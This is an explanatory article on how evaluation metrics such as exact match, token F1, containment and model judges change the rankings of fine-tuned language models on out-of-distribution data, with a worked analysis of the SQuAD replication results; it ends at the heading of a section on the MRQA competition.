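# Out-of-distribution accuracy of fine-tuned language models: how the choice of metric changes model rankings

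## What does it mean to rank fine-tuned models on out-of-distribution data?

A large language model is first pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning is any further training on data for a particular task or behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on inputs paired with the answers the developers want, which makes those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

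Researchers usually test a fine-tuned model by shuffling one dataset, training on most of it and testing on the rest. This is an in-distribution (ID) test, because the training and test data come from the same source. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data whose texts, questions, labels or answer conventions differ from the fine-tuning data. Interest in OOD tests grew because ID scores overstated how well models handle other data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 400 papers in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* and described how models reached human-level scores on held-back data, then did much worse when the genre, sentence structure or wording of the task changed. Such changes are common in real use. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, count steady performance on data unlike the training data as one part of robustness,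 alongside resistance to typos, rephrased prompts and deliberate attacks.

A test set is called "out-of-distribution" only in relation to the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data are often unknown and may have included the test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) ran two kinds of contamination check on the models they fine-tuned. Most of the results were inconclusive, though the checks showed no sign of outright memorisation.

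### What can change between training and test

Question answering offers the cleanest example of a new text source. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs Wikipedia paragraphs with questions whose answers are phrases in the paragraph. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated its collection procedure on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. For example, a newspaper passage that mentions Robert F. Kennedy's family is paired with the question "How many kids did Robert F. Kennedy have?" and the answer 11. More than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard lost on average 3.8 points of F1 (a score for word overlap with the reference answer) on the newspaper questions, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. Human answerers lost at most 3.0. The models date from 2020 and earlier,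 but the design is still worth copying because almost nothing except the text changed.

Question style can also differ between datasets. SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions while looking at the paragraph. Natural Questions uses queries that people typed into Google, and RelationExtraction's questions are filled-in templates such as "Where was x educated at?". *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) put 18 such datasets into one format, gave competitors six for training and tested on the other twelve.

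Out-of-distribution data can have a different label balance from the training data. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language-understanding tasks, includes two datasets, MRPC and QQP, in which the model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. They do in 68% of the pairs in MRPC, which uses sentences from online news, and in 37% of the pairs in QQP, which uses questions from the website Quora. A model that always answers "yes" would therefore get 68% accuracy on MRPC and 37% on QQP without using the texts at all.

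A new answer convention is easier to overlook. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) describes a multiple-choice science question about a runner's average speed. The pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the final result conventionally goes in a box (a frame drawn by a LaTeX command), the model ends with a boxed B. Both answers are correct, but whether both are scored as correct depends on the grading program.

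Out-of-distribution data can also consist of new combinations of known parts. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, trained models to turn English sentences into logical formulas. Some nouns occurred in training only as subjects ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and in the test as objects ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Accuracy was 96–99% on the ID test and 16–35% on the new combinations. These figures are dated, because the models were small networks without pretraining. They also need careful interpretation, because *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the required formula had a large effect on the scores.

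Formally, a dataset is a sample from a distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and right answers y, which factors into p(x) and p(y|x). Hupkes and colleagues call it covariate shift when only p(x) changes. New texts, new question styles and new combinations are all covariate shifts, at least in principle. The names for other shifts are inconsistent. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), label shift means that the class proportions p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), where the same input now has a different right answer. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls that concept shift. A new answer convention is a change in p(y|x) if y is the literal string that the marking program expects.

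Most real test sets mix these changes. Going from MRPC to QQP, for example, changes both the text source and the label balance. Miller and colleagues held the collection procedure fixed for this reason. Human scores on SQuAD and on NewsQA, a news dataset with its own collection procedure, differ by 10 F1 points, so a model's drop in score between the two can't be attributed entirely to the model.

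### From one question to a place on the leaderboard

A fine-tuned model might answer the Kennedy question with "According to the passage, the answer is 11 kids." The reference answer is "11". Getting from this response to the model's rank takes several steps.

An extraction rule picks the answer out of the response for the marking program, for instance by taking whatever follows "the answer is". Here that leaves "11 kids." with its full stop. A rule that accepts only boxed answers would find nothing and mark the item wrong. Lyu scored the same stored responses to 500 ARC-Challenge questions twice. Reinforcement learning appeared to add 30.6 points of accuracy under a box-only rule, but it added 9.8 under a rule that accepts a stated answer in either form.

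The usual SQuAD normalisation rules then lowercase the string and remove punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Here they remove the full stop but keep "kids". They would not change "eleven" to "11".

Exact match gives the response 0 because it isn't identical to the reference answer. Token F1 gives it two thirds, as partial credit for the shared word. A human or model judge who decides whether the two answers mean the same would presumably give it 1. Generated database queries and programs can also be scored by execution accuracy, which checks whether running them produces the right result. The score also depends on the list of reference answers. Miller and colleagues collected at least two extra answers to each question from other workers, and a response has to match only one of them. If any worker had typed "11 kids", exact match would also give 1.

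The test-set score is the average over all items, in this case 10,065 newspaper questions. On classification tasks, one can instead average within each class first and then across classes, or report only the score of the worst-scoring group of items.

Averaging over test sets can skew a ranking because questions in small sets count for more. Fisch and colleagues ranked systems by the macro-average, the plain mean of the twelve test-set scores. Most of the sets have about 1,500 questions, but one, on biological processes, has 219, so each of its questions counts about seven times as much as a question from one of the large sets.

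The last step, turning scores into ranks, also involves a choice. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on eight GLUE tasks, tested them on OOD data for each task, and reported each model's mean score and mean rank across tasks. Of two small models, ELECTRA-small comes 11th and T5-small 14th by mean score, but T5-small comes 11th and ELECTRA-small 16th by mean rank. T5-small scores higher on five of the eight tasks, by up to five points, but ELECTRA-small leads by twelve points on CoLA, which tests whether models can tell if sentences are grammatical. The CoLA score is a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100, not an accuracy, and the mean combines it with seven scores of other kinds.

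The choice of metric affects every step after the model has responded, but it doesn't change the responses. Anyone who has kept them can therefore score them again under another rule without retraining anything, as Lyu did on an ordinary processor.

### Putting a number on the difference between two rankings

When a change of metric reorders a table of models, a rank correlation measures by how much. Kendall's tau works by pairs. Take every pair of models and check whether both metrics put the same one ahead:

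τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank A, B, C, D, E by exact match and A, C, B, D, E by a judge's scores. Only B and C swap places, so nine of the ten pairs agree, one disagrees, and tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. *Signal and Noise* (2025) expresses tau equivalently as twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus 1. With 29 models there are 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.8 would mean that about 41 pairs disagree.

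Spearman's rho uses the distance that each model moves. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

B and C each move one place, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because rho uses squared rank differences, a large drop by one model lowers it sharply. If A drops from first to last and the other four models each move up one place, tau is 0.2 and rho is 0.

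These formulas assume that no two models tie, but ties are common on small test sets. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which compared rankings of 29 models on native and translated benchmarks, used the tau-b variant to handle ties. Tau-b counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement and reduces the denominator to compensate.

With five models, Kendall's tau is 0.8 whether first and second place swap or fourth and fifth do, though only a swap at the top changes the winner. *Gold vs. Translation* therefore also counts how many models appear in the top three, or the top five, of both rankings. In one of its comparisons, the strongest models kept their order, but changes in the middle and bottom of the ranking lowered tau. Tau also does not depend on the size of the gap between scores, so a swap between models a tenth of a point apart lowers it as much as a swap between models ten points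 apart.

### What depends on the order

Researchers use rankings to decide which training method or model design to call robust, and engineers use them to choose which model to run. In the MRQA competition, the winning system used newer pretrained models than the organisers' baseline and averaged 72.5 F1, 10.7 points above that baseline, a result that later teams can use to decide what to build on.

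The choice of metric can change conclusions about model design. Yang and colleagues concluded that a model's architecture matters more for OOD robustness than its size, partly because the T5 models rank close together whatever their size. T5-large, T5-base and T5-small come 2nd, 6th and 3rd out of 19 when ranked by performance drop, the fall from the ID score to the OOD score. Ranked by OOD score, the same three come 2nd, 6th and 14th, in order of size. The comparison across model families may still support the conclusion (ELECTRA-base outscored the much larger GPT2-large), but the T5 evidence depends on ranking by performance drop.

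The choice of test set can also affect which model someone picks. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets. On MNLI, which is a lot like SNLI, the largest OPT model came first with 86.0%, ahead of the largest OLMo2 model with 84.1%. On PAWS, which consists of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, that OPT model scored 49.7%, no better than chance, and the OLMo2 model scored 69.6%. The means over all seven datasets were 63.9% for OPT and 70.2% for OLMo2, so a team that tested only on MNLI would have picked the model with the lower mean.

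Test sets rank models differently in part because some models have had more training than others on the kind of task being tested. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings agreed much better once every model had trained on the task before the test, so a low rank on an unfamiliar dataset may partly reflect a model's lack of earlier training on that kind of task.

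## How do exact match and its alternatives score an answer?

Suppose a test question asks when a bridge reopened. The reference answer is "1945", and a fine-tuned model answers "in the spring of 1945". Exact match gives this answer 0, token F1 gives it 0.4, and a search for the reference inside the answer gives it 1. All three metrics compare the answer with the reference without using the question.

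### Exact match, raw and normalised

Raw exact match compares an answer a with a reference r character by character:

EM(a, r) = 1 if a and r are identical, otherwise 0

Hugging Face's *Exact Match* documents one implementation of the metric, which can be set to ignore case, punctuation, digits or any pattern the user supplies. On the documentation's four toy pairs, which include "YELLING" against "yelling" and "agent007" against "agent", the score rises from 0.25 under the default settings to 1.0 with all of these options on. The digits setting would be unsuitable for the bridge question because it deletes all digits before the comparison, so "1945" and "1946" both become empty strings and match.

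Normalised exact match cleans both strings first, and a match with any one reference is enough:

EM(a) = max over references r of [norm(a) = norm(r)]

The bracket is 1 if the two cleaned strings are equal and 0 if not. The usual clean-up is the SQuAD normalisation from the Kennedy example, and Hugging Face hosts a copy of the official script. It removes the article from the bridge answer, leaving "in spring of 1945", which doesn't match "1945" and so still scores 0.

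These rules reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Deleting the apostrophe turns "Napoleon's" into "napoleons", which doesn't match "napoleon". *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) lists that pair among correct answers that score zero. Deleting the decimal point turns "1.5 million" into "15 million", so the script counts a tenfold error as an exact match. *Quasar* (2017) reports that people tested on its questions under similar rules lost marks for typing "0" where the reference had "zero".

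The rules are also specific to English. For French, *FQuAD* (2020) replaced the three English articles with a list that includes "le", "la", "les" and "des". The English script would delete "an", the French word for "year", from French answers.

Papers use the name "exact match" for comparisons that clean up the text in different ways. *LitSeg* (2026) lowercases the text and removes punctuation but not articles, so "the spring of 1945" and "spring of 1945" would not match. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of 30 models, uses "exact match" for the raw comparison and "quasi-exact match" for the comparison after lowercasing and removing extra whitespace, punctuation and articles. Exact match is HELM's default for multiple-choice sets such as MMLU and HellaSwag, and quasi-exact match is the default for BoolQ (yes/no questions)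 and IMDB (film reviews), among others. Natural Questions and two other question-answering sets use word-overlap F1. HELM calls all of these "accuracy", so readers need to know the task to interpret an accuracy figure from HELM.

Another variant, quasi-prefix exact match, accepts an answer that begins with the reference after normalisation. If the reference is "1945", then "1945, in the spring" would pass, but "in the spring of 1945" would not. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023) used this metric alongside the other HELM metrics.

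### Containment

Containment match looks for the reference inside the answer:

C(a, r) = 1 if norm(r) occurs in norm(a) as a run of whole words, otherwise 0

The bridge answer receives full credit. Researchers use containment when models rarely give a bare answer. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports exact match but relies mainly on containment for this reason. It also distinguishes the whole-word rule from an older substring rule, which it describes as too permissive. Under the substring rule, the reference "11" matches any answer that mentions 1911.

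*Not One Belief* (2026) counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. If the reference were "in the spring of 1945", the answer "1945" would count as correct, which seems fair, but so would "spring", which omits the year.

Longer answers are more likely to contain the reference. A response that listed every year from 1940 to 1949 would be marked correct on the bridge question. Containment also ignores negation. In an example from *Not One Belief*, "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" passes when the reference is Edward Hopper. The problem mattered most for Mistral, one of the models in that study, because its answers were long, and the researchers had a language model read all of them in full as a check. An error that favors wordy models can change a ranking even if it's rare on average.

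A results table doesn't always show that the metric was containment. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), for example, gives an answer an "EM" of 1 if the normalised reference appears anywhere inside it, because the system writes long answers that would almost never match a short reference exactly. Its EM figures are therefore not comparable with those from SQuAD.

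### Token F1

For token F1, let |a| and |r| be the numbers of words in the normalised answer and reference, and s the number of words they share, counting repeats. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer:

precision = s / |a|  recall = s / |r|

F1(a, r) = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2s / (|a| + |r|)

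After the script removes "the", the bridge answer has four words, including the reference's only word. Precision is therefore 1/4, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4. If there are several references, the script keeps the highest F1. An answer with no shared words gets 0.

Extra words from a misplaced boundary lower F1 more when the reference is short. If an answer contains the whole of a k-word reference plus e extra words, its F1 is 2k/(2k + e). One extra word lowers F1 to 0.67 when the reference has one word but only to 0.95 when it has ten, while exact match is 0 in both cases.

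F1 counts every word equally, regardless of how much it affects the meaning. Against the reference "P is not equal to NP", the answer "P is equal to NP" has an F1 of 0.91. Bulian and colleagues found a similar case in SQuAD, where "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP". F1 also ignores word order, so "Germany invaded Poland" scores 1 against "Poland invaded Germany". A correct answer scores 0 if it shares no words with the reference. For a SQuAD question about whether Tesla graduated, the reference is "no", so "He never graduated from the university" scores 0.

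F1 also depends on the unit used to measure overlap. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so *JaQuAD* (2022) computes F1 over characters. An answer unrelated to the reference can then earn partial credit because the two share one character.

EM and F1 both take the maximum over references, so an extra reference can raise an answer's score but never lower it. If the ID test has three references per question and the OOD test has one, part of the drop in score between them comes from the number of references. *Metrics*, the current HELM documentation from the Stanford research center CRFM, also describes "score@k", which takes the best score among a model's k responses, while the plain score uses only the first response.

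Unanswerable questions need a separate rule. *BOS Summary* (2026), which still uses SQuAD-style EM and F1, follows the convention of QuAC, a dataset of conversational questions. If at least half of the references for a question are marked unanswerable, the model gets credit only if it declines to answer. Otherwise, the scoring program drops those references and scores the answer against the rest.

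### Judges

A judge reads the question along with the answer and the reference. Bulian and colleagues told human raters that an answer can replace the reference if, given the question and the passage, it has at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous.

This test is asymmetric, unlike EM and F1. For the question "When did the bridge reopen?", "in the spring of 1945" can replace "1945", but not the reverse, because "1945" leaves out the season. If the question were "In what year did the bridge reopen?", either answer could replace the other. Likewise, for a SQuAD question about which types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" is as good as the reference "secondary school teachers", because the question already mentions teachers. A judge can also accept 50–140 cm for 0.5–1.4 m, which is the same range, though the two have an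 F1 of 0.

Human judging is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) removes the options from multiple-choice questions, has the tested model answer freely, and uses a second model to check whether the response matches the reference answer. This is easier than judging without a reference, where the judge has to work out the right answer itself.

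Model judges also make errors. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, warns that they can favor longer responses and change their verdict when the order of two candidates is swapped. He recommends checking a judge against a smaller set of human-reviewed answers before using it at scale. *Not One Belief* did this and kept containment as its main metric because the judge missed the accuracy threshold set in advance.

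The table shows the string metrics' scores for three answers and the verdict a careful judge would probably give if the question were "When did the bridge reopen?"

| Metric | "in the spring of 1945" against "1945" | "1945" against "in the spring of 1945" | "in the spring of 1946" against "in the spring of 1945" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised (quasi-) exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
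| Quasi-prefix exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Containment of the reference in the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Containment in either direction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Judge | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only answer with the wrong year has the highest F1. For database queries and programs, execution accuracy avoids the problem of wording.

### Multiple-choice questions

On a multiple-choice test, the model may not have to write anything. The evaluation program can feed it the question, compute how probable the model finds each option as a continuation, and take the most probable option as the model's answer. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the score of option i is a sum over its tokens:

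ℓᵢ = Σⱼ log P(token j of option i | question, earlier tokens of option i)

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to present the options. In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and the program scores the full text of each option. In the lettered form, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the program scores the letters. In the hybrid form, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the program scores their full text.

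Full-text scoring tends to favor short options, because every additional token lowers the sum. Suppose ℓ is −4 for the wrong option "1944" and −8 for the right option "in the spring of 1945". The wrong option has the higher raw score, so it counts as the model's answer. Dividing by the number of characters gives −1.0 for the 4-character option and −0.38 for the 21-character one, so the model now gets the question right. A third method, PMI normalisation, subtracts the option's log-probability without the question. This removes the advantage of common phrases.

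The program can then count how often the right option ranks first, or average the probability the model gives it. The average can show improvement that hasn't yet changed which option ranks first.

Such choices can reverse most of a ranking. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models, which differed only in their pretraining data, under two setups. One used the cloze form, raw scores and accuracy, while the other used the lettered form, scores divided by length and the probability of the right answer. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The model trained on a web corpus called MADLAD-400 went from first to last. The setups also differed in how they rescaled and averaged the tasks, so the changes can't be attributed to the scoring of options alone.

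Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, isolated the scoring rule more cleanly. They measured how accuracy changes when a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, stores its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The test has 2,000 items, each with a correct and a made-up answer to choose from. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points under the cloze form with length normalisation and by a statistically insignificant 0.8 without it. Under the lettered form, it fell by 13.6 points with the options in their original order and by 7.3 when averaged over two orders. The change to 4 bits altered which answer position the model preferred, and lettered scores are sensitive to that preference. Fine-tuning comparisons also test one model before and after a change on the same questions, so a fine-tuning method that shifted a preference for "A" or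 "B" would affect lettered scores in the same way.

The alternative is to let the model write a response and extract its choice. A rule that accepts only a letter would give "in the spring of 1945" no credit, even if option C were "1945". Researchers often can't choose which method to use. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open-weight models by option probability but closed models by their written responses, because outsiders can't get the closed models' probabilities. *Global PIQA* (2025) uses option probability for models that have only been pretrained and written responses for instruction-tuned models. If someone compared a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version this way, the metric would change along with the model, and the difference in score would reflect both changes.

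### When exact match and token F1 disagree

EM and F1 are closely related, and some algebra shows when they rank two models differently. Write both as fractions between 0 and 1. An exact answer has an F1 of 1. Let m be the mean F1 of the answers that are not exact. The overall F1 is then

F1 = EM × 1 + (1 − EM) × m

and subtracting both sides from 1 gives

1 − F1 = (1 − EM)(1 − m)

The F1 shortfall is the share of inexact answers times the average credit those answers lose. This identity holds for ordinary questions, but the SQuAD script has one exception, which occurs when the reference is the single letter "A". Normalisation deletes the letter as an article, so a correct answer gets an EM of 1 and an F1 of 0. The script is therefore unsuitable for lettered multiple-choice answers.

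Suppose model A answers 6 of 10 questions exactly and shares no words with the reference on the other four. Its EM and F1 are both 60. Model B answers 5 exactly and averages an F1 of 60 on the other five. Its EM is 50, but its F1 is (5 × 100 + 5 × 60) / 10 = 80. Model A leads by 10 points on EM and trails by 20 on F1.

In general, if A has the higher EM, B has the higher F1 exactly when

m_B − m_A > (1 − m_A)(EM_A − EM_B) / (1 − EM_B)

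In the example, the right-hand side is 1 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, so any average above 0.2 on B's inexact answers would have reversed the order.

The average F1 of answers that fail exact match (EM) is m = (F1 − EM)/(1 − EM), which can be computed from published scores. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported human scores of 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1, so m was about 0.43. Most of the mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential phrases, not from real disagreement about the answer. A high m doesn't always mean that the answers are nearly right, because an answer that drops "not" can also get a high F1.

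### Why new data can widen the differences

Where an answer begins and ends is partly a convention, which models learn from their fine-tuning data. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked the crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD's questions to highlight the smallest part of the paragraph that answered each one, and asked the workers who supplied additional answers for the shortest span. Their 2016 logistic regression model had features that steered it toward the answer lengths and positions most common in training. It could choose only grammatical units, such as complete noun phrases, and only 77.3% of the correct answers in the development set were such units. On the rest, it couldn't get an exact match however well it located the answer, but it could still earn partial credit under F1.

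Later models have no such hand-built features, but they still learn from examples where answers start and stop. People have to learn this too. When Miller and colleagues built their newspaper, Reddit and Amazon test sets, they noted that new crowdworkers don't know how much detail a typical SQuAD answer includes. To set a strong human baseline, the researchers themselves answered 500 practice questions from SQuAD's training set and compared their answers with the references before taking the test.

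On an ID test, the references follow the convention that the models have learned, so more of the inexact answers should be real errors than on an OOD test. On an OOD test, a correct answer can fail to match because it includes more or fewer words than the reference, and its F1 depends on how many words the model tends to include. Suppose the new reference is "spring of 1945". A model that answers "1945" gets an F1 of 0.5, and a model that answers "in the spring of 1945" gets 0.86. Both answers have the right year and an EM of 0. If each model behaves this way across many questions, their values of m diverge, even if they were equal on the ID test.

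A given difference in m also affects F1 more when EM scores are lower. Suppose model A leads model B by one point of EM, 80 to 79, and A's inexact answers average 0.40. By the condition above, B's inexact answers must average above about 0.43 for B to overtake A on F1. If the EM scores fall to 50 and 49 on new data, and A's average stays at 0.40, B needs an average above about 0.41.

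## Do exact match and F1 rank question-answering models alike on new text sources?

Exact match (EM) and F1 rank about a hundred models in nearly the same order on SQuAD-style questions about newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews. But models with similar scores often swap places, and one leading model, XLNet, falls from 34th by F1 to 102nd by EM on the newspaper questions. The scores come from Miller and colleagues, who published both for every model in their 2020 replication of SQuAD. The models are old, so the results are more useful as evidence about the metrics than about current systems.

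### How the researchers built the test sets

Besides the newspaper, Reddit and Amazon questions, Miller and colleagues collected new questions about Wikipedia as a control. They could use this set to check whether years of competition had fitted the models to SQuAD's original test questions, or whether collecting the data again had itself changed the scores. They drew 48 articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had used, in versions from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. The newspaper passages come from New York Times articles published in 2015, the Reddit passages from posts of January 2016, and the Amazon passages from reviews of home and kitchen products. Each of the four sets has between 7,938 and 10,065 questions, with passages that match SQuAD's in length.

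Crowdworkers saw the original interface and instructions, and earned the original hourly rate adjusted for inflation. Each question writer could ask up to five questions about a paragraph. Two details had to change: the platform, because the one SQuAD's creators used had closed, and the workload, which fell from a whole article to at most five paragraphs.

The models were submissions to the SQuAD leaderboard, ranging from small networks without pretraining to BERT and XLNet, pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019. The researchers ran each one with the weights and settings its developers had submitted. They added five systems from the MRQA competition, all trained on SQuAD and five other datasets. Some models failed to run on some of the test sets, so the published rankings cover 96 to 112 models.

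### How far scores fell

The table shows the average drop in points from the original SQuAD. The human figures are averages for three of the researchers, who each answered about 1,000 questions per set. The human EM averages are calculated from their individual scores.

| Test set | Models, F1 | Models, EM | Humans, F1 | Humans, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
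| New York Times | 3.8 | 5.75 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 | 9.4 |

For the models, both metrics put the four sets in the same order of difficulty, and EM makes every loss larger.

The human results depend more on the metric. The study's summary reports little to no drop for people on new text. This fits their F1 but not their EM, which fell by about nine points on Reddit and Amazon. Part of that fall was not caused by the text source, because the same people lost 5.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions. Relative to EM on those questions, people lost 3.1 points on Reddit and 3.6 on Amazon, while the models lost 15.4 and 20.2. So people's scores fell much less than the models' on the new sources by either metric.

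On the newspaper questions, EM and F1 differ on whether the best system, Delphi, matches people. Its EM of 86.9 is level with the human average of 86.8, but its F1 of 93.4 is below the human average of 95.0. The EM tie is approximate, because each person answered only about 1,000 questions and each human EM score is therefore uncertain by two points or more in either direction. On Reddit and Amazon, the human average is higher on both metrics.

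Miller and colleagues tested whether the questions themselves explained the models' losses. Reddit has a somewhat different mix of answer types from SQuAD, such as names, numbers and phrases, but that difference would account for only two or three of the 14.0 points of F1 that the models lost. Differences in sentence structure would account for 1.9 points, and differences in the reasoning required would account for almost none. Faulty questions don't explain the losses either. The researchers checked 1,839 of the Amazon questions by hand, removed 46 and deleted bad reference answers from another 282. The models' average F1 on the cleaned set changed by 0.09 points, and their order stayed the same.

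### How well SQuAD scores predict the new ones

A model's SQuAD score predicts its F1 on new text more reliably than it predicts its EM. Miller and colleagues fitted a straight line from the SQuAD score to the score on each new set. R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, was 0.97 for F1 on the New York Times questions, 0.91 on Reddit and 0.89 on Amazon. For EM, it was 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85.

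A probit scale, which stretches differences between scores near 0% and 100%, improves the fit somewhat. It raises R² for F1 to 0.94 on both Reddit and Amazon. For EM, it makes almost no difference on the newspaper and Reddit questions but raises R² to 0.88 on Amazon.

On the newspaper questions, XLNet's EM score is more than 30 points below the line. By a rough calculation from the published scores, this gap accounts for most of the variation that the line doesn't explain, so the weak fit doesn't mean that EM is erratic for models in general.

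### XLNet's fall

XLNet ranks first on the original SQuAD by both exact match and F1. The table shows how it does on each test set. The last column, m, is the average F1 of the answers that are not exact matches.

| Test set | F1 | Rank by F1 | EM | Rank by EM | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 95.1 | 1 | 89.9 | 1 | 0.51 |
| New Wikipedia | 92.3 | 1 of 104 | 84.2 | 1 of 104 | 0.51 |
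| New York Times | 84.4 | 34 of 104 | 50.9 | 102 of 104 | 0.68 |
| Reddit | 79.0 | 21 of 96 | 43.1 | 89 of 96 | 0.63 |
| Amazon | 81.7 | 7 of 112 | 53.9 | 53 of 112 | 0.60 |

M-NET, a model from the lower part of the SQuAD leaderboard, has an F1 of 75.9 and an EM of 65.4 on the newspaper questions. XLNet's F1 is 8.5 points higher than M-NET's, but its EM is 14.5 points lower. M-NET's inexact answers have an average F1 (m) of 0.30. With these EM scores, the flip condition requires XLNet's m to be at least 0.21 higher than M-NET's, and it is 0.38 higher.

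An answer that shares no words with the reference gets an F1 of zero. XLNet's average F1 on the newspaper questions is 15.6 points below the maximum, so at most 15.6% of its answers can have no overlap. Since 49.1% are inexact, at least a third of all its answers share some words with the reference without matching it. The scores don't show which words were extra or missing.

Harder questions alone don't produce this pattern. The researchers also ran the models on an older adversarial test, in which a sentence added to the Wikipedia passage is meant to mislead the model. XLNet lost 18.6 points of F1 and 18.7 of EM on that test and ranked second on both metrics. On the newspaper questions, it lost 10.7 points of F1 and 38.9 of EM.

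The pretrained model can't be the whole explanation either, because other models that start from XLNet do well on the newspaper questions. XLNet-123 scores 92.8 F1 and 86.0 EM, and Delphi ranks first on both metrics. The problem seems to be specific to one submission.

Newspaper text and web posts can contain special characters, such as curly quotation marks, that make two strings differ even if they look alike. Miller and colleagues tested whether these characters caused the large drop by normalising the Unicode characters and replacing Unicode punctuation with ASCII equivalents, but the drop remained. They gave no other explanation, so the cause is still unknown.

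A team choosing a model would make quite different decisions depending on which score it used. F1 is probably the more relevant score for software that highlights a passage for a reader, since a span with an extra word may still be usable. If the software instead copies the answer into a database field, XLNet would fill about half the fields with something other than an accepted answer.

### The other models

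Without XLNet, the F1 and EM rankings are almost as similar on new text as on SQuAD. The correlations below are Spearman's rho between the two rankings, calculated for this reference from the published ranks.

| Test set | Models | Rho, all models | Rho, without XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 104 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| New York Times | 104 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| Reddit | 96 | 0.964 | 0.995 |
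| Amazon | 112 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

The row for the original SQuAD uses the 104 models that also ran on the newspaper questions. It is the baseline because EM and F1 don't rank models identically on in-distribution data either.

XLNet alone has a large effect on rho. On the newspaper questions, it moves 68 places between exact match and F1, which accounts for 4,624 of the total of about 5,650 in squared rank differences. Kendall's tau changes less, from 0.93 with XLNet to 0.95 without it. About 200 of the 5,356 pairs of models change order, and 68 of those pairs include XLNet.

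Of the other 103 models, 90 differ by at most four places between the F1 and EM rankings. The largest difference is 12 places, for a BERT system with adversarial training from the MRQA competition, which ranks 29th by F1 and 41st by EM. But that system already ranked 11 places lower by EM than by F1 on the original SQuAD, so the new text explains little of the difference.

The highest-ranked models also keep nearly the same order under both metrics. On the newspaper questions, the top four by either metric are Delphi, XLNet-123, XLNet-123++ and SpanBERT, though the two XLNet variants, a tenth of a point apart on each metric, swap second and third. On Amazon, both metrics rank the top four in the same order. On Reddit, Delphi is first by both metrics, but SpanBERT is half a point ahead of XLNet-123 on F1 and half a point behind it on EM.

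These correlations are high in large part because the models' scores vary so widely. F1 on the newspaper questions ranges from 51.7 to 93.4, and any sensible metric would separate most of those models. The two metrics agree much less on models with similar scores. The 14 models ranked 11th to 24th by F1 all score between 87.4 and 89.4. Within that group, rho between the two rankings is only 0.47, and the two metrics order about a third of the pairs differently. Most of the 14 are modified BERT models, and papers proposing a new method usually compare models like these.

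### The MRQA competition

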